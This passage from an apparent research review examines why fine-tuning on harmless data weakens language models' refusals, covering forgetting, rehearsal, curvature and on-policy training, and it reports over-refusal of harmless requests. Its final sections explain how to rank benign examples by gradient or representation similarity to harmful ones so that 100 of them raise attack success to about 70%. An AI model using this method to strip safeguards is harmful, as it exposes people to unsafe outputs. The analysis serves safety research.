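EWC did much worse on GSM8K, and on the Python task it cut the share of solved problems from 20.7% to 8.5%. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also found EWC unreliable. They fine-tuned three aligned models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. On AdvBench, EWC lowered the average ASR from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench, EWC slightly raised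 the Llama model's ASR, from 27.8% to 31.0%. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities hardly helped any of the three models. Such failures are hard to interpret, since they could mean that the theory is wrong or that the penalty's strength or Fisher values were badly chosen.

Another approach is to prepare the model before fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training that searches for a solution around which the safety score changes little, so $H$ in the expansion is small. Mistral and Qwen models trained this way kept more of their safety score when they were later fine-tuned on Alpaca.

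### Preserving refusals or teaching new ones

A model trained on a mixture of arithmetic and refusals will refuse more often whether or not it has forgotten anything, so lower attack success rates after rehearsal are weaker evidence for forgetting than they seem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the effect of restoring forgotten safety training from the effect of training the model to refuse more in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

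Researchers used LoRA to train Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on science questions, code completion and German news summaries, one task after another, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples. A HarmBench classifier then judged the models' answers to 240 harmful requests. Averaged over the six orders, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

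They then added the same 500 stored examples in two ways. In one, the model trained on written target answers, which were refusals for the 350 harmful requests and helpful answers for the 150 harmless ones. In the other, the DER version, the model trained only to reproduce the output scores it gave before fine-tuning. They also used the OR-Bench-hard test to measure how often each model refused harmless requests that look harmful. The averages below cover three of the six orders.

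| | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: ASR | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written target answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Old output scores (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Training on written refusals took Mistral far below its original ASR, so most of that drop came from new safety training. It also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. DER left both models close to their original behavior, including its flaws. A method that prevents forgetting should have this effect, so the DER result is better evidence than the refusal result that rehearsal prevents the loss of safety training.

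*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that too many safety examples make a model reject harmless questions, and that adding more does not always improve safety. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned models on partly harmful maths data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning.

Task order mattered a great deal in the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Science questions raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4% when they came first, but the average was 47.7% when they came last. Code completion raised the rate for both models when it came first, but lowered it by 2.5 to 15 points in all four sequences that ended with it. Lack of rehearsal cannot explain this reversal, because code gives no practice at refusing in either position. The dot product can explain it, because its sign depends on the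 model's weights when training on code begins.

### Training on the model's own answers

An aligned model would rarely choose the wording of the answers in Alpaca or Dolly, so training has to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. For each target token, the gradient pushes its score up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

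Training on the model's own answers, known as *on-policy* training, mostly involves tokens of the first kind. If the model trained on a random sample of its answers, the pushes would cancel out on average and it would learn nothing. Reinforcement learning instead selects among the answers by giving more weight to those that earn a reward.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this reduces forgetting. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on maths, science questions and software tool use, by ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

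The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's behaviour had changed on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over the new task's requests $x$. Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probability for each answer $y$ and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model's, and the sum is zero if they agree everywhere. A curve fitted to this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse. One of them weighted each change by its Fisher value, much as EWC does, and accounted for only 58%, which may help to explain EWC's patchy record.

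The result does not require reinforcement learning. In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the least change from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They say they do not know why a large change on the new task disrupts old skills. None of their six tests measured refusal. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy training causes less forgetting, and mentions preserving safety behaviour as a possible use.

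Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) did measure refusal in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed the Llama 2 chat model each training request with its reference answer and had it rewrite the answer in its own words. They then fine-tuned the model on these rewritten answers, using 2,000 examples from each large dataset, and searched its responses to AdvBench's harmful requests for keywords that indicate refusal.

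| Training data | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Dolly | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The original model's rate was 0.2%. So for Alpaca and Dolly, most of the apparent damage came from how the answers were written, not from the tasks. However, a keyword search gives better scores to models that keep their stock phrases, and a model trained on its own prose is more likely to keep them. The published version of Alpaca also contains a few harmful requests, and Llama 2 may have rewritten those answers as refusals, which would amount to rehearsal.

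If the on-policy account is right, reinforcement learning on harmless tasks should do little damage to safety. Ai2's last training stage for Olmo 3 is one case in its favour, since it had no safety category and did not lower the model's safety score. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or a piece of code works. They used a HarmBench classifier to judge the models' answers to five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training and rose by 24.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning.

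That contrast overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning. The ordinary fine-tuning figure rests on two reasoning models that other groups had built with other data. Several of the reinforcement-learning models started from pretrained versions with few refusals to lose, and one of these, a mathematics model, already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set. In the fairest comparison, between models that all began as Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and trained on maths, reinforcement learning still did some damage, but less than ordinary fine-tuning. On the largest set, the harmful rate was 9.9% before training, 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and 27.5% and 50.3% for the two models with ordinary fine-tuning.

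Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into types, each with a success rate $g$ and a safety rate $s$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each type by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in average safety is then at most

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with both quantities taken over the original model's answers. If successful answers are neither safer nor less safe than others, safety does not change. The mathematics is sound, but it treats each prompt separately. Benign fine-tuning does its damage when training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to another through the shared weights, and the proof leaves that out.

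Safety training can cause forgetting too, and often makes a model worse at reasoning. According to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the loss is smaller when the model learns safety from its own sampled answers. This is consistent with the view that refusal is not uniquely fragile.

### Rebound towards pretrained behaviour

In ordinary forgetting, changes made for other reasons damage the old skill without moving the model towards any particular behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*: further training tends to move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity.

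Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller fine-tuning set. Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that as $D_3$ grows, the model's compression of $D_2$ worsens faster than its compression of $D_1$, by a factor on the order of $|D_1|/|D_2|$. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, alignment deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining. They compare the datasets to springs in series, where the weakest spring stretches most.

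The theorem applies to a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning uses only the third, after training on the other two has ended, so the theorem is more an analogy for fine-tuning than a derivation of its effects.

Their main experiment has a similar gap, because it tested unsafe data rather than harmless data. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but became unsafe faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe answers directly train a model not to refuse, so a fast drop after training on them does not show that harmless data would have the same effect.

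Bach and colleagues provide some evidence from harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different fifths of the Dolly dataset and measured how far each resulting model was, in KL divergence, from the pretrained model and from the aligned one. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to the pretrained model than training on those with middling gradients (0.51 against 0.68), and further from the aligned one (0.14 against 0.06). Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. These figures only compare selections of data, and we can't tell from them how far either model had moved back toward the pretrained model without knowing the aligned model's own distance from it.

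### What forgetting leaves unexplained

Saying that a model has "forgotten" to refuse describes the outcome, whatever the mechanism, and does not explain why some harmless datasets are so much worse than others. In the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, GSM8K and the film reviews had the same number of examples and no refusals, but they led to ASRs of 66.0% and 6.2% respectively. The Python data had twice as many examples as GSM8K and did less damage. The expansion allows for such differences, because $g_{\text{new}}$ depends on the data. But then the explanation lies in the gradients, and it must still cover why arithmetic solutions conflict with refusal and film reviews hardly do.

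Forgetting by itself also doesn't explain why models would lose refusal before other skills. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's task sequences, plain fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on earlier tasks by at most 2.3 points on average, while Llama's ASR rose by 27.7 points. Across the methods that Bach and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B's average ASR ranged from 18.3% to 44.2%, but its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed between 84.7 and 84.9.

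Their results are also hard to explain if a single process causes both the loss of earlier tasks and the loss of safety. Under plain fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B lost an average of 18.5 points on its earlier tasks and had an ASR of 16.6%. Llama 3.1 8B forgot almost nothing of its earlier tasks but had an ASR of 44.2%. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a general tendency to forget should have given Qwen3 4B the higher ASR.

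Refusal is not always lost before other abilities, however. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their models' answers to ordinary requests with those of text-davinci-003. The original Llama 2 chat model won 66.0% of these comparisons. It won 27.6% after plain fine-tuning on Alpaca and 65.1% after training on its own rewritten answers. Helpfulness fell along with refusal, and the same remedy preserved both. Tests of factual knowledge or common sense may be poor at detecting what fine-tuning damages.

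Defenders of the forgetting view can argue that refusal is fragile because developers teach it with few examples, whereas a model practises grammar and common sense throughout pretraining. Differences between models loosely fit this explanation. The Llama 2 that Alssum and colleagues aligned with 10,000 examples lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Meta's chat version, which had much more extensive safety training, lost none on AdvBench in the study by Eiras and colleagues. By the keyword count of Yang and colleagues, it gave 17.9% unsafe answers. The tests and judges differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

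A direct test would vary the number of safety examples, apply the same harmless fine-tuning to every model and compare how much safety each one lost. Ji and colleagues came closest, and their result counts against this reply, since the models with more safety training deteriorated faster. However, they fine-tuned on unsafe answers, and a model that starts out safer has more safety to lose. Another useful test would teach a harmless habit, such as giving every recipe in metric units, with as few examples as refusal, and then fine-tune on Alpaca. If the habit faded as quickly as refusal, rarity would be a sufficient explanation. Otherwise, the explanation would have to involve something particular to refusal, such as which weights it depends on or how directly helpful answers work against it.

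## The view that unrelated training drifts into safety-critical weights

Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens a model's refusals, though it should do little harm if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, because an update unrelated to safety would almost entirely miss those directions. A model with 3 billion weights has 3 billion independent directions. If 1,000 of them matter for refusal, a random update puts on average 1,000 / 3,000,000,000 of its squared length into them, or about 1 part in 3 million. Squared length matters because, near its minimum, the safety loss grows with the square of the distance.

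Random changes to a model's weights are harmless up to a point. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of four aligned models and tested them on 80 AdvBench requests. Each model stayed about as safe as before while the noise was small, then lost its safety abruptly. So fine-tuning updates that reduce safety must either be very large or point in particular directions. The second is plausible because gradients are far from random. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that gradients soon settle into a small set of directions in which the training loss curves most, and these may overlap with the directions that matter for refusal.

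The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. The usual evidence for a small number of sensitive directions is an experiment by Boyi Wei and colleagues. Removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% did almost nothing. But in a model with 3 billion weights, 3% is 90 million. If each of those weights were a separate sensitive direction, a random update would put 3% of its squared length into them, and the puzzle would be much less striking.

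### How training could bend towards sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions and still end up moving along them, because its direction changes as the weights change.

They define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability of the desired answers. Close to the aligned model, it is roughly $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for those answers. This is the curvature term of the earlier loss expansion, with $F$ in place of $H$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest, let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let $H_{\text{new}}$ be that loss's matrix of second derivatives. The argument requires three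 conditions at the aligned model:

1. **Few sensitive directions.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **A start at right angles.** The gradient hardly points into the sensitive directions: $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Bending.** The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds: $\lVert F^{1/2}P H_{\text{new}}\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$.

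The product $H_{\text{new}}\,g$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move along it. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the path of training is approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}H_{\text{new}}\,g.$$

By the second condition, the first term barely enters the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term does, so the drift into them grows with the square of time. Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of time:

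$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by $2^4 = 16$, so halfway through a run the model would have only a sixteenth of its final safety loss. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why refusals can seem intact and then collapse within a few steps.

A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Let the safety loss be $400w_1^2$, so that only $w_1$ matters for refusal, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-w_2 - w_1w_2$. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so training at first changes only $w_2$. Once $w_2$ reaches 0.1, the gradient is about $(-0.1, -1)$, and training also increases $w_1$. At training time $t = 0.1$, $w_1$ is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.01. At $t = 0.2$, $w_1$ is about 0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.16,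 16 times as large.

### Gaps in the proof

The theorem gives a lower bound that applies only near the aligned model. It treats training as a smooth flow along the gradient, without the noise of small batches or AdamW's rescaling. The main version also assumes that the model already answers harmful requests exactly as its developers intended, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

Even then, the fourth-power term does not lead from the start. The full lower bound on the drift is

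$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\;t - O(t^3),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. The middle term allows for the small initial overlap. Until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}/\gamma$, that term is the larger one and the bound guarantees nothing. If the initial overlap is real, the early safety loss may grow with $t^2$, so that doubling the time multiplies it by only 4.

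The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. It squares the drift, subtracts an error of order $t^3$ and concludes that the loss grows at least as fast as $t^4$. But for small $t$, a cubic error can be larger than a fourth-power term, so the conclusion does not follow.

The argument can fail if the sensitive directions turn as the weights move. Changing the safety loss in the two-weight example to $400(w_1 - w_2^2/2)^2$ leaves its curvature at the start exactly the same, and all three conditions still hold. But the path now runs almost along the bottom of a curved valley, so the safety loss at $t = 0.2$ is about 0.00002 instead of 0.16.

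Springer and colleagues consider turning in an appendix, where they require the bending to be stronger than the turning. Turning is of the same order as the drift and can cancel it, although the main text describes it as a matter of constant factors and lower-order corrections. The theory therefore describes one way harmless training could damage safety, but it does not establish the paper's claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable".

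The paper also concludes that defences based on first-order gradients cannot prevent the drift. This is true of a defence that identifies the sensitive directions once, before training. But A-GEM, which kept nearly all refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, remeasures the safety gradient at each step, so it can block a drift that begins late.

### Concentration and overlap in real models

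Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their account on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. To check the first condition, they computed gradients for 100 safe answers and used random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. For every kind of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues of the matrix built from these gradients were far larger than the rest. Some concentration was certain, because 100 gradients give at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. They did not run the same test on an unrelated skill, so the result does not show whether safety is unusual.

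They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
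| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They also calculated an overlap score for each model, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights by the end of training. When all the weights were trained, the models trained on risky financial advice and bad medical advice had high scores, similar to those of models trained on openly harmful data. Models trained on summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths problems scored much lower.

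That pattern is real, but it is weak evidence about benign data, because bad advice is not benign. The selected Alpaca examples are benign, and training on them raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70, but their overlap score did not clearly differ from those of the ordinary datasets. The overlap score therefore failed to flag the one harmless dataset that someone had picked out as dangerous. A low overlap score did not guarantee safety either, since training on random maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42.

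With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original $F$ a poor guide. Noise from the random projection, or the variety of the Alpaca data, may also have obscured the result for the selected examples.

The larger problem is that the overlap score does not measure bending. It depends only on where the weights end up, so a model that moved straight into the sensitive directions from the first step would get the same score as one that curved into them later. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the second derivatives would take too much computing power. That is true of the full matrix, but the third condition needs only the product $H_{\text{new}}\,g$, which one can approximate by taking a tiny training step and measuring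 how much the gradient changes. Another simple test would be to save the weights every few steps and check whether the drift grows with $t$ or with $t^2$.

### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give grounds to doubt the puzzle's assumption that harmless training doesn't need to change weights in the directions on which refusal depends. They compared the weights of aligned and pretrained models to find the directions in which alignment had changed them most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

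The top directions contained no more than their proportional share of either update's squared length, much as the random-update argument predicts. But the part of each update in those directions had a larger effect than an equally large part in random directions. It improved maths more after training on maths, and increased harmfulness more after training on harmful answers. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions from an update from training on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, maths ability and harmfulness fell together.

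They conclude that the directions affect the model's behaviour in general, including safety. If so, training on arithmetic would use these directions because they help the model learn arithmetic, and no bending would be necessary. However, they derive their directions from weight differences, and these may not match the directions that Springer and colleagues derive from $F$.

An update can be almost perpendicular to the direction in which alignment moved the weights and still be very damaging, which matters for any claim that an update is at right angles to safety. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the weight change from harmful fine-tuning in Llama 2 had a cosine of only about 0.0006 with the alignment direction. Safety still fell quickly when the weights moved along the harmful direction, whereas the model tolerated much larger movements along the alignment direction.

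### Curvature before and after benign training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how safety curvature changes during benign fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, both as released and after further safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca or Dolly examples for 5 epochs (only 25 steps), with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

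| Model | Added safety examples | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

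These are among the largest losses reported for ordinary benign data. Guo and colleagues contrast them with a mild decline in other abilities, but Llama's decline was not so mild. The released model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%.

To measure curvature, they took 100 prompts from the larger safety-training set and computed the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. They used these gradients to build a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, and took its largest eigenvalue as the measure of sharpness. They did the same for SciQ, a set of science questions, a comparison that Springer and colleagues lack. In the released model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27.1% for SciQ, which suggests that refusal depends on fewer directions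 than answering science questions does.

The training on 10,000 safety examples then reduced the model's safety sharpness about 100-fold across most layers. The 25 steps on Alpaca reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it again in the last layer. In that layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the output of its feed-forward block, safety sharpness rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained on SciQ and then on Alpaca, SciQ sharpness in the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a fragile route from the model's internal representations to its output, and that benign training disrupts this route.

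The hundredfold change may be due in good part to how Guo and colleagues measured it. They used the *empirical Fisher*, which takes gradients for fixed target answers, whereas the true Fisher uses answers sampled from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) showed that the empirical version shrinks towards zero as a model fits its targets, even if the true curvature does not. That could have happened here, because the prompts came from the set on which the model had just trained for five epochs.

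When a model chooses between two tokens and the probability of the target rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to its score falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The empirical Fisher is the square of this gradient, so it falls a hundredfold. The true Fisher is $p(1-p)$, which falls only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099.

The same effect would make the empirical Fisher rise again once refusals became less probable, so the sharpening could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. But poorer fit alone does not easily explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the change in the last layer is probably not just an artifact.

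Sharpness also cannot be what makes a model unsafe. The released model had an attack success rate of only 6.2%, yet its last layer was about nine times sharper than the flattened model's was after the Alpaca training, if the hundredfold flattening held in that layer too.

The finding of renewed sharpness and the apparently contrary result in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) can both be correct. Bach and colleagues compared the pattern of curvature around Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning, and found a difference of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. They measured the difference by correlation, which ignores scale, so they would have found no difference if every curvature had become ten times larger. Their loss also measures how well the model predicts harmful text, not how probable a refusal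 is.

Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA and ASAM, two training methods that they expected to limit sharpening. ASAM steers training towards weights around which the fine-tuning loss is flat. For the models with 10,000 added safety examples, ASAM reduced the ASR after 100 Alpaca examples from 59.6% to 42.1% for Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% for Qwen. LoRA reduced it to 11.0% and 2.5%. With only 5,000 safety examples, the LoRA figures were higher, at 31.2% and 16.7%. These results fit their account, but they did not measure safety curvature in these models, and either method could have helped by changing the model less.

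### Where the two accounts conflict

Both groups find that refusal is most sensitive to a small number of directions, but they disagree about whether an aligned model is sharply curved in those directions before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues argue that it is, and that this is why a small drift does so much damage. Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model flatter and that sharpness returns during fine-tuning.

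Springer and colleagues theorize that the safety loss from a given drift is proportional to the curvature at the start. A model that is 100 times flatter should therefore be much harder to damage. Guo and colleagues found that 10,000 extra safety examples lowered Llama's ASR after Alpaca training only from 75.4% to 59.6%, and Qwen's ASR was slightly higher with them than without. Even if the true flattening was closer to ninefold, curvature at the start seems to be a poor predictor of how much safety a model will lose.

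Guo and colleagues measured only the curvature of safety, so their results do not refute the bending, which depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Their results are evidence against relying on a Fisher matrix from before training, as the overlap score does, because the last layer's largest eigenvalue changed more than tenfold within 25 steps.

The two groups also point to different parts of the network. Guo and colleagues locate the change in the last layer, and their separate experiments on activations gave the same result. Springer and colleagues found the greatest overlap in the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token pays to the others.

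When Guo and colleagues trained the released Llama on 5,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100, training took 50 times as many steps, but the attack success rate was slightly lower, at 71.2% compared with 75.4%. Any fourth-power growth must have ended within the first 25 steps. Safety measurements from those steps would be the most useful additional evidence, but neither group reports any.

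## The view that some harmless examples act like harmful ones

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones damaged its safety far more than fine-tuning it on 100 random ones. Forgetting and drift cannot explain that gap without an account of how the examples differ. Luxi He and colleagues had offered one in 2024, proposing that some harmless examples change a model's weights in much the same way harmful examples do. On this view, a small part of a harmless dataset causes most of the damage, and developers can find that part before training.

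Both selection methods start with ten harmful requests and their harmful answers, taken from the illegal-activities category of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used. The methods then rank every harmless example by how closely it resembles these ten in the model's internal numbers, rather than in wording. One of the top-ranked Alpaca examples is a request for five ways to motivate yourself, answered with advice to set small goals and take regular breaks.

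### Representation matching

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. He and colleagues take the final hidden state at the last token of the answer, which can draw on everything in the request and the answer, and let it stand for the whole example. If $h(z)$ is this vector for a harmless example $z$, and $h(z')$ the same for a harmful example $z'$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

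$$\cos\big(h(z), h(z')\big) = \frac{h(z)\cdot h(z')}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(z')\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each harmful example, the method selects the harmless examples with the highest cosines, and together these form the training set. This takes little compute, because the model only has to process each example once.

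He et al. reason indirectly, though, by assuming that training on examples with similar representations will change the weights in similar directions. This may not hold, because the change also depends on how far the model's predictions are from the target answer.

### Gradient matching

Gradient matching compares the gradients of harmless and harmful examples. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at the aligned model's weights. To first order, one training step on a harmless example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on a harmful example $z'$ by $\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z')$. If this product is positive, training on the harmless example makes the harmful answer more probable.

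He and colleagues compute the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, since the raw gradients favoured short answers. Each gradient has one entry per model weight, about 7 billion here, so comparing every candidate with every harmful example would be very slow. Instead, they average the gradients of the ten harmful examples into one vector, $g_{\text{harm}}$.

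Ranking by $g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ alone turned out not to work. Their final method adds a second reference set, which consists of the same ten requests paired with refusals and other safe answers from an aligned model. If $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of this set, the two-sided score is

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}} = g(z)\cdot\left(g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

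A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have much in common, such as language and topic. The second set is used to remove whatever their gradients share, through the subtraction in the form on the right. This leaves the direction that favours the harmful answer over the refusal.

The score can also be interpreted in terms of probabilities. A step on $z$ raises the log-probability of the harmful answers by about $\eta\, g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ and that of the refusals by about $\eta\, g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$. If the gradients were unscaled, $\eta$ times the score would be about the change in the log of the ratio of the first probability to the second. This ratio determines whether the model refuses, so a harmful answer can become more probable without making the model less safe, provided the refusal's probability grows by a larger factor.

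A made-up example with two-dimensional gradients shows how the rankings can differ. Let $g_{\text{harm}} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0.8, -0.6)$. The first coordinate represents what harmful answers and refusals have in common, and the second represents how they differ.

| Candidate | Gradient | Similarity to harmful answers (one-sided score) | Similarity to refusals | Two-sided score |
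|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, −0.44) | 0.46 | 0.98 | −0.53 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

The one-sided score ranks A above C, even though training on A should make the model safer, because it would strengthen refusals about twice as much as harmful answers. Training on C would make refusals less probable and leave harmful answers as probable as before. The two-sided score ranks C equal to B, while the one-sided score ranks them at opposite ends.

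### How much damage 100 examples can do

The main experiments are the 25-step runs on Llama 2 described earlier, which changed all 7 billion weights of the chat model at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. GPT-3.5 only judged the answers to AdvBench. The table gives the average ASR over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
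| 100 examples from representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 examples from two-sided gradient matching | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| The whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

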